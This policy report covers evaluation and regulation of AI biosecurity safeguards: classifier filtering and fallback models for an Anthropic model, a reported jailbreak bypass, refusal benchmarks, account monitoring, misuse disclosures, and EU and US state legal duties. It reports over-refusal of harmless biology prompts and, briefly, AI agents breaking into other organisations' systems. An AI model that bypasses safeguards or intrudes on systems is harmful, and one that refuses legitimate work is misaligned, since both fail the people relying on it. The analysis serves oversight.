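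In a Science commentary reported in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, Thomas Inglesby and Hanke argue that nobody should use AI to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes. They also want developers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data. These rules would not restrict phage research, because phages infect bacteria, and they are simple enough for a small laboratory to follow. They would restrict vaccine research more, depending on which sequences count as sensitive.

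Controlled access to data could reduce that drawback. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern certain biological data the way hospitals and scientists handle sensitive health records. Vetted virologists could then train specialised models on the data using secure computers, while public models would exclude it. The framework can do little about the many sequences that are already public, but it would be more useful for new laboratory data that links changes in a virus to its behaviour. Pannu and colleagues identify the shortage of such functional data as a current barrier to more capable models, so funders should decide who may use it before paying to collect it.

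## How safeguards and use are checked after release

Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 on its own servers, so unlike the Evo 2 team, it keeps control of its model after release. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model Anthropic placed close to the CB-2 threshold. Fable 5's safety therefore depends on safeguards that Anthropic has to keep testing.

### How Fable 5 filters biology questions

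The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop Fable 5 from responding on restricted topics. On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers that covered most requests about biology and chemistry, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It said it made this change because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

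In the Claude app, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, and the app tells the user about the switch. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get an error with a reason instead, unless they turn on the fallback.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a narrower classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with expert advice, and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 fell by about 85 per cent, mostly because Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers therefore cannot yet rely on Fable 5.

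Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole Fable 5 release by weeks or months. Releasing with the less precise one was reasonable, since the company can loosen a filter later but cannot take back dangerous help. But this choice relies on the fallback model being safe to offer, and that model gets stronger whenever Anthropic replaces it with a newer Opus. An evaluation plan should treat the fallback model as part of Fable 5's safeguards and require new tests when that model changes.

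### Why access stopped in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

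The concern was about cybersecurity rather than biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

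Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. But comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to judge a bypass, because it shows whether attackers gained anything new. The dispute arose partly because the company and the government had not agreed how serious a bypass must be before a model goes offline.

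Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many tasks it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A version for biology should give the most weight to how far the bypass takes users beyond existing tools, because a narrow bypass that helped a capable group create a pandemic agent would be far worse than a broad one that only produced textbook material.

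### What a safeguard evaluation measures

A safeguard evaluation should measure how many harmful requests the safeguards stop, how many harmless ones they block, and how well they resist experts who keep trying to get past them. Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own, since a filter that stops every harmful request may do so by blocking everything.

Anthropic's reported 85 per cent drop in fallbacks is hard to interpret, because fallbacks would also drop if the new classifier missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate for before or after the change.

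To check how well safeguards resist attack, testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite them. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests. Before Fable 5 launched, an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results concern the cybersecurity classifiers, and the launch announcement gives no equivalent figures for biology.

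A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak does not rule out that a team of ten working full time could find one in less than a week on average. If testers found them at a steady average rate of one every 330 hours, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about one time in 20. A developer should report the hours, the testers' skill and access, and any partial successes.

### What BioTIER found

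SecureBio's *BioTIER*, published in July 2026, measures the first two quantities for many models at once. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for all ordinary users.
- **Dual-use research** has 149 prompts that models should answer only for verified scientists.
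- **Related biology** has 144 harmless prompts, many of them close to the boundary, which models should always answer.

SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained the substance of what the user asked for.

Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, more than any other model, while most models answered over 98 per cent of them. The harmless prompts it refused were mainly near the boundary, so its filter seems too strict around sensitive topics rather than across biology in general.

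In July, SecureBio repeated the test on four leading models that it had first tested in May:

| Model | Dangerous or dual-use prompts refused in May (%) | Refused on 2 July (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |

The models' answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Google DeepMind had evidently strengthened Gemini's safeguards without making it much less useful, while GPT-5.5 had become more permissive.

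BioTIER also found that the models share a weakness on one dangerous topic, which SecureBio does not name. For each of the four strictest models, this topic accounted for more than 40 per cent of the prompts that the model should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A model can therefore have an overall refusal rate of 95 per cent even though its safeguards barely work on one topic.

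The benchmark asks each question once, directly, without trying to get around refusals, so it does not measure resistance to attack. It also does not check whether answers are correct or practical. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users, so a high refusal rate protects the public only against help that other models cannot give. Strict safeguards on Fable 5 are justified mainly by what it can do that freely available models cannot.

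### Testing each deployment

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the lack of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, with the rate of false positives.
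2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major deployment, instead of each model once.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as the model's biological abilities grow.
5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment of the safeguards.
6. Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
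7. Add other forms of oversight wherever vetted users face fewer restrictions.

Fable 5 shows why the third recommendation matters. If SecureBio sent a BioTIER prompt to Fable 5 through the developer connection, a block would count as a refusal. In the app, the same prompt would get a reply from an Opus model, which might answer it. Vetted users of Mythos 5 have fewer restrictions, and some business customers have different data storage rules. One score for "Fable 5" would not describe all of these arrangements.

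GovAI's report also notes that current evaluations largely ignore access controls and monitoring. This is a serious omission because developers rely on both when a classifier makes a mistake.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose a developer receives a million biology requests a month, of which 100 are attempts at misuse. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests. It therefore flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 in every 100 flagged requests are legitimate.

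The share of flagged requests that are harmful is:

s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of all requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, the result depends mainly on f:

| Change to the example | Requests flagged | Share that are harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
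| None | 10,098 | 1 |
| The classifier catches every harmful request | 10,099 | 1 |
| False positives fall by 85 per cent | 1,599 | 6 |
| False positives fall by 90 per cent | 1,099 | 9 |
| Misuse is ten times as common | 10,980 | 9 |

Even after a large improvement in the classifier, the great majority of users it flags would still be legitimate. A flag may be enough reason to send a request to a weaker model, which does the user little harm, but it is poor grounds for banning anyone.

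Reviewing accounts instead of single requests can help. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and ten of the accounts belong to attackers. The developer investigates any account with at least three flags. If the false positives fall randomly on legitimate users, only about 11 innocent accounts reach three flags, so nearly half of the investigated accounts belong to attackers.

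In practice, false positives cluster among users such as virologists, who ask about viruses all day. If the same 9,999 false positives came from about 1,000 virologists whose every request looked suspicious, the developer would have to investigate all of them to find the ten attackers. Average figures hide this clustering. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, but a working virologist could have triggered them in almost every session. The best way to keep such users out of the pool of suspects is to verify them before they start using the model.

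### Account reviews and stored conversations

A classifier screens an exchange as it happens, while an investigator can compare weeks of messages and find out who sent them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps in this work: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify those responsible where possible, ban their accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. In an earlier account of its protections, Anthropic said it pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

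Investigators need records of how models are used. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that normally have their data deleted immediately. It said the records would help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

The company relaxed this rule in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced a system in which business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This protects trade secrets and patient data, but a dishonest customer would review its own misuse. A plan should require an independent reviewer for accounts that repeatedly trigger the biology classifiers.

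### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases. All involved users in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service, and none involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

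| Research | How far the safeguards stopped it |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | The classifier blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | The classifiers confined the work to two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | They did not block it, and Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
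| A collection of venom peptides and a system for optimising them | They left the work largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of toxins | They left the work largely unimpeded |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request. The request's subject and a link to a military research institute led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists disguised access to Claude through a service that retained no data. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Bans evidently slow such a group down but don't keep it out, so a developer should keep looking for it after closing the case.

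In the influenza case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models mostly gave clerical help, and it sees the case as evidence that its safeguards push such work onto weaker models. That interpretation is reasonable, but these weaker models also refuse far less often than stronger ones. On BioTIER, Sonnet 4 refused 28 per cent of dangerous and dual-use prompts and Haiku 4.5 41 per cent. Developers need to keep monitoring older models for as long as they offer them.

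The orthopoxvirus case is more troubling for Fable 5 because Opus 5 takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a biology request. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, so falling back to it does not limit a skilled user to basic help. The classifier allowed this help partly because the application aimed to weaken the virus, though knowledge of the same genes could help someone strengthen a virus.

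Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons. It concludes that no classifier can reliably infer a specialist's intentions, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

The disclosure is valuable because, to Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published evidence of this kind before. But Anthropic selected the cases and did not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The cases also do not show how common misuse is. In a separate 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

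### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for research, while its other safeguards stay in place. The company enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In September, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In its earlier scheme to exempt users from the classifiers, Anthropic checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and protected its information.

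OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements. Before granting access, OpenAI considers signs of good governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards make legitimate work difficult for some researchers.

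Both schemes rely heavily on the user's institution, which is a weak test by itself. In the chikungunya case, the documents suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. A developer should also approve the specific project and each person working on it, and check that their later requests match the proposal. These steps would provide the added oversight that GovAI recommends for users with fewer restrictions.

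The companies' monitoring is harder to compare. Anthropic's disclosure gives outsiders some idea of what its investigators find and miss. OpenAI has invited outside groups to assess its monitoring from inside the company, which could be a stronger check if those groups publish their findings. BioTIER provides evidence of stronger filtering after release at Google DeepMind, but a refusal benchmark cannot show whether anyone investigates the accounts behind blocked requests.

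### Which findings should reopen an assessment

Most jailbreaks should lead to new safeguard tests but not a new capability assessment. Anthropic ran much of its weapons testing on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5, so it had already considered what the model could do if its refusals failed. Developers should reopen a capability assessment when evidence suggests the model can do more than earlier tests found.

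The following deadlines would be demanding but realistic, given that a comparison of benchmark scores takes days and tests of a specific bottleneck can take a couple of weeks:

| Finding | What to reassess | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Users got more advanced help than the tests had predicted | Capability: specialists grade the conversations | 7 days, then a full assessment within 30 if they confirm it |
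| A new tool or training method clearly improves similar models | Capability: repeat the short tests with the new method | 14 days |
| A laboratory trial finds a larger benefit than the developer had assumed | Capability of every model at least as strong | 14 days |
| Someone steals the model's weights | The danger from the model with no safeguards | 7 days |
| A universal jailbreak defeats the biology classifiers | Safeguards: restrict access first, then retest | 24 hours to restrict access, 7 days to retest |
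| The refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts moves by 5 points | Safeguards: find the cause and retest | 7 days |

The last trigger requires the developer to repeat the same prompts at least monthly, because BioTIER recorded shifts of 12 to 28 points within weeks. Each deadline should run from the day the developer receives the evidence, so that a slow investigation doesn't postpone it. Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents would apply separately.

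Under these rules, the orthopoxvirus case would have started a review of Opus 5. Specialists could have graded its grant application alongside applications written by experienced virologists, without knowing which was which. If they had rated it as highly as the experts' work, Anthropic would have needed to reconsider its assessment of Opus 5 and its use of the model as Fable 5's fallback. The investigators who find such a case should have the authority to start the review without approval from the team that sells the model.

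## What the EU Code of Practice requires of developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own safety frameworks and can change them. In the European Union, the AI Act makes some of the work described in such frameworks a legal duty for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights.

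Article 55 does not specify how long a test should take or who should run it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out these details in its safety and security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which is binding whether or not the developer signs.

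### Who has signed and what the others must show

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include DeepSeek, whose V3.1 model refused fewer dangerous and dual-use prompts than any other model tested on BioTIER. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

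A developer that has not signed the Code must show compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, adds that the Code informs how the Commission judges these alternatives. Meta, which has not signed, can therefore choose different methods, but it will probably need tests and records about as thorough as the Code's. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

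Developers of biological AI models such as Evo 2 may not have these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2's training far exceeded that amount, but it generates DNA sequences. The online magazine Tech Policy Press sees a contradiction here, because the Act's criteria for systemic risk mention models that work with biological sequences. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the Act's wording ambiguous and want these duties to apply to developers of such models. The Code more easily covers a language model that operates Evo 2, because signatories must consider the software that people are likely to connect to their models.

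### Biological risk and the developer's own tiers

Every signatory must assess four risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could achieve. This definition covers the dangers from both novices and experts. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, so the company should have to explain to the regulator how it addresses the danger from experts.

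The signatory describes its approach in a safety framework, which must define measurable, capability-based tiers for CBRN risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The framework must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. This estimate is useful because safeguards can take months to build.

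A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if the risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguard failures. But the developer defines the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. The requirement that tiers be "measurable" could still matter, because a regulator could use it to ask Anthropic which results would count as crossing its CB-2 threshold.

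Some companies keep their legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, written primarily for California's frontier AI law. Anthropic still treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets a company promise more than the law requires, but readers have to check which document contains a particular biological test, because a regulator will hold the company mainly to the document containing its legal commitments.

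### When tests fall due

The Code sets out two levels of testing. At the lighter level, developers run evaluations such as automated benchmarks at trigger points throughout a model's life. These may be dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development, wider user access or new tools. Developers choose and justify the trigger points, and the Code sets no maximum interval between them. Google DeepMind could probably keep using judgment to set much of its schedule, but it would have to explain its trigger points to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

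A full assessment is due on three occasions:

- before the developer places the model on the market
- when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better test method
- at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable ones on the market

The developer can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a model already assessed. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

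The Code lets developers reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. In July, Google DeepMind relied on February's CBRN results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The Code might allow this, but the AI Office could ask why those results still applied.

The developer sends the AI Office a model report containing its full assessment. The report must justify accepting the risk and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results, any human baselines and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore inspect test material that would be too dangerous to publish, while the public gets a summary.

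The AI Office does not approve models. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market, so officials may first see the evidence that day.

### What counts as an adequate test

Evaluations in a full assessment must be accurate in the test setting, informative about the real world and reproducible. Samwald and colleagues give examples of how to show this, including using large enough samples, ensuring adequate statistical power and keeping test questions out of the training data. The AI Office could therefore challenge a developer that cited a trial with 77 people in each arm as ruling out a doubling in novices' success.

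Elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant attackers and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. This standard is demanding if the scenario involves a well-funded group, and the computing budget Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 on its RNA task might not meet it. Developers must also test whether safeguards withstand further training meant to remove them, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

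The requirements for resources are less exact:

- **Staff** need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work would indicate this.
- **Time** should suit the risk and the method. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate in most cases.
- **Computing** budgets must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but there is no minimum figure.
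- **Access** includes, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

The Code's figure of twenty business days is four weeks, whereas SecureBio had about a week for GPT-5.5. Because the Code gives this figure as an example, a developer can use less time if it can explain why.

### When outsiders must test the model

Independent external evaluators must also test the model for CBRN risk. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. It is unclear how this applies to a group like SecureBio, which licenses tests to several of the companies whose models it examines. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations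 discussed a proposal in July 2026 and asked for clearer criteria on financial independence.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. An early search might include a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer can also skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability. The reference can be a model that has completed a full assessment or one that was on the market before the Code came out.

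This exception saves experts' time, but small gains in capability could add up over several releases, because a new model that has completed its own full assessment can serve as the reference for the next, even if no outsider tested it. The AI Office could address this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

After releasing a model, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

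### Who is responsible inside the company

A developer must divide responsibility for systemic risk among several levels of the organisation. The Code presumes that it has done so if it follows this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Supervises the whole process |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks their own work creates |
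| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Must not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Reports to the board or another independent body |

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that the division of responsibilities needs more clarification than these two duties, and offers a detailed checklist for it.

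The separation between the third role and the business is stricter than anything Google DeepMind has published about its own governance. But the arrangement does not specify who decides whether to release a model. The model report must describe how the company made that decision, so a regulator can find out afterwards.

### One model from training to its first anniversary

Suppose a signatory starts training its strongest model on 4 January 2027, knowing that it will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and launches it on 1 June. A year of updates follows, during which someone steals the weights. Ignoring public holidays, these dates apply:

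| Date | What the developer does | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Starts training and runs lighter tests | At trigger points it chooses |
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission of the model | Two weeks, under the Act |
| 15 February | Confirms its safety framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days |
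| 15 March to 9 April | Holds a public call for outside evaluators | 20 business days, as an example |
| 26 April to 21 May | Runs the full evaluations with them | 20 business days, as an example |
| 1 June | Launches the model and submits its report | By the time of launch |
| 22 June | Submits the full report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one | 15 business days |
| 1 December | Updates the report after a new full assessment | Six months |
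| 10 January 2028 | Discovers the theft | The clock starts |
| 15 January | Submits an initial incident report | Five days |
| 12 February | Submits an intermediate report | Four weeks |
| 3 April | Adds biological software, having finished a new full assessment | Before the change goes live |
| 10 April | Gives the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after confirming it |
| 30 April | Submits a final report, having completed corrective measures on 1 March | 60 days |
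| 1 June | Reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it followed it | 12 months |

The Code sets no date for a biological test between 22 February and 1 June, when the model is easiest to change. Testing in that period depends on the trigger points the company chose. In this example, the full evaluations end six business days before launch, which leaves almost no time to build a safeguard. A developer that took the tests seriously would have to be ready to delay the launch.

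### Reporting serious incidents

The developer's first report is due within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental rights

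The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. This rule is sensible for a cyberattack, which leaves traces on computers. It is harder to apply to an outbreak because investigators may take months to identify the cause, and longer to connect it to a chatbot.

The Code sets no fixed deadline for reporting misuse that has not yet harmed anyone. In a case like the chikungunya research that Anthropic disclosed in September, the developer would have to consider whether the misuse was a near miss that undermined its model report. If so, it would have to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". This is too weak for biology, where the main purpose of monitoring is to find the danger before anyone falls ill.

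### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a recall. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the AI Office gained 38 staff and that the Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

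The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked unnamed developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents developers and he quotes the letters' title.

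In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These requests may be the August letters, since the subjects match. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

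Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The answer could also matter for biology. If the Act does not cover models that a company uses only internally, it would not require Anthropic to assess the biological risk of Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

The EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, as Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports. No EU body appears to have announced similar tests for biology. In January 2027, the AI Office will hold a workshop on giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's models and staff, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

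### Too much freedom or too many duties

In its October report, GovAI argues that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. Their methods and baselines differ, which makes the results hard to compare. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, Anthropic calls a score of 22.1 per cent notable, while OpenAI's threshold is 31 per cent, although both companies base their figures on human experts. GovAI also finds that evaluations don't cover trusted access enough, and that outsiders know little about how developers respond to worrying findings.

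Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Bertuzzi reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The most serious burden is probably time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart, and a four-week evaluation would take up much of that interval. Developers can save time by reusing earlier results for a minor update, but not for a much stronger model.

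The duties do not look excessive for the largest developers, which already do much of this work voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with such voluntary practices in detail. Even the Active Site trial, which the Code would not require for every model, cost only $1.9 million. A small company with a strong open-weight model would find it harder to recruit specialists and outside evaluators. The Code lets small companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

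The complaint about discretion is stronger because it concerns the result that should stop a release. A developer could follow every procedure and still set its highest tier too high for any foreseeable model to reach. Writing a score into law would not solve this, because the score could become outdated as quickly as the expert average on VCT did.

The AI Office can at least review the developer's choice, which is the main advantage over a voluntary framework. It can ask why the developer set a tier where it did, and run its own tests on the model if the answer is poor. To make this review easier, GovAI wants developers to link each capability threshold to a named response and to report biological uplift in a standard format. Some of GovAI's recommendations would need new guidance or a revised Code, but the AI Office could begin sooner by asking each signatory which biological test result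 would make it withhold its next model.

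## What California, New York and Illinois require of developers

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to write and publish its own safety plan, and the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks it. The developer decides which biological tests to run and which results should stop a release. These rules are lighter than the EU's, under which the AI Office can question a developer's reasons for accepting a biological risk and run its own tests.

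### Which developers the laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day but does not require developers to have a safety plan until 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

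The California, New York and Illinois laws define the risk in almost the same words and list the same ten subjects for a safety plan. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* stresses how similar the laws are, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, which fits less well for biological testing.

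All three states' laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

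Evo 2 falls outside these laws. Its training used about one forty-fourth of the computing threshold, and a model that produces only DNA would be unlikely to meet the requirement of "generality of output". New York's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), also exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

A start-up with a very capable open-weight model and revenue of $400 million would only have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety plan or a summary of its biological tests. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so they would not cover the start-up. Basing duties on revenue is a poor fit for open-weight models, because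 nobody can recall one after its release, whatever its developer's revenue. California's definitions may change, because a state department must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

### How the laws define biological risk

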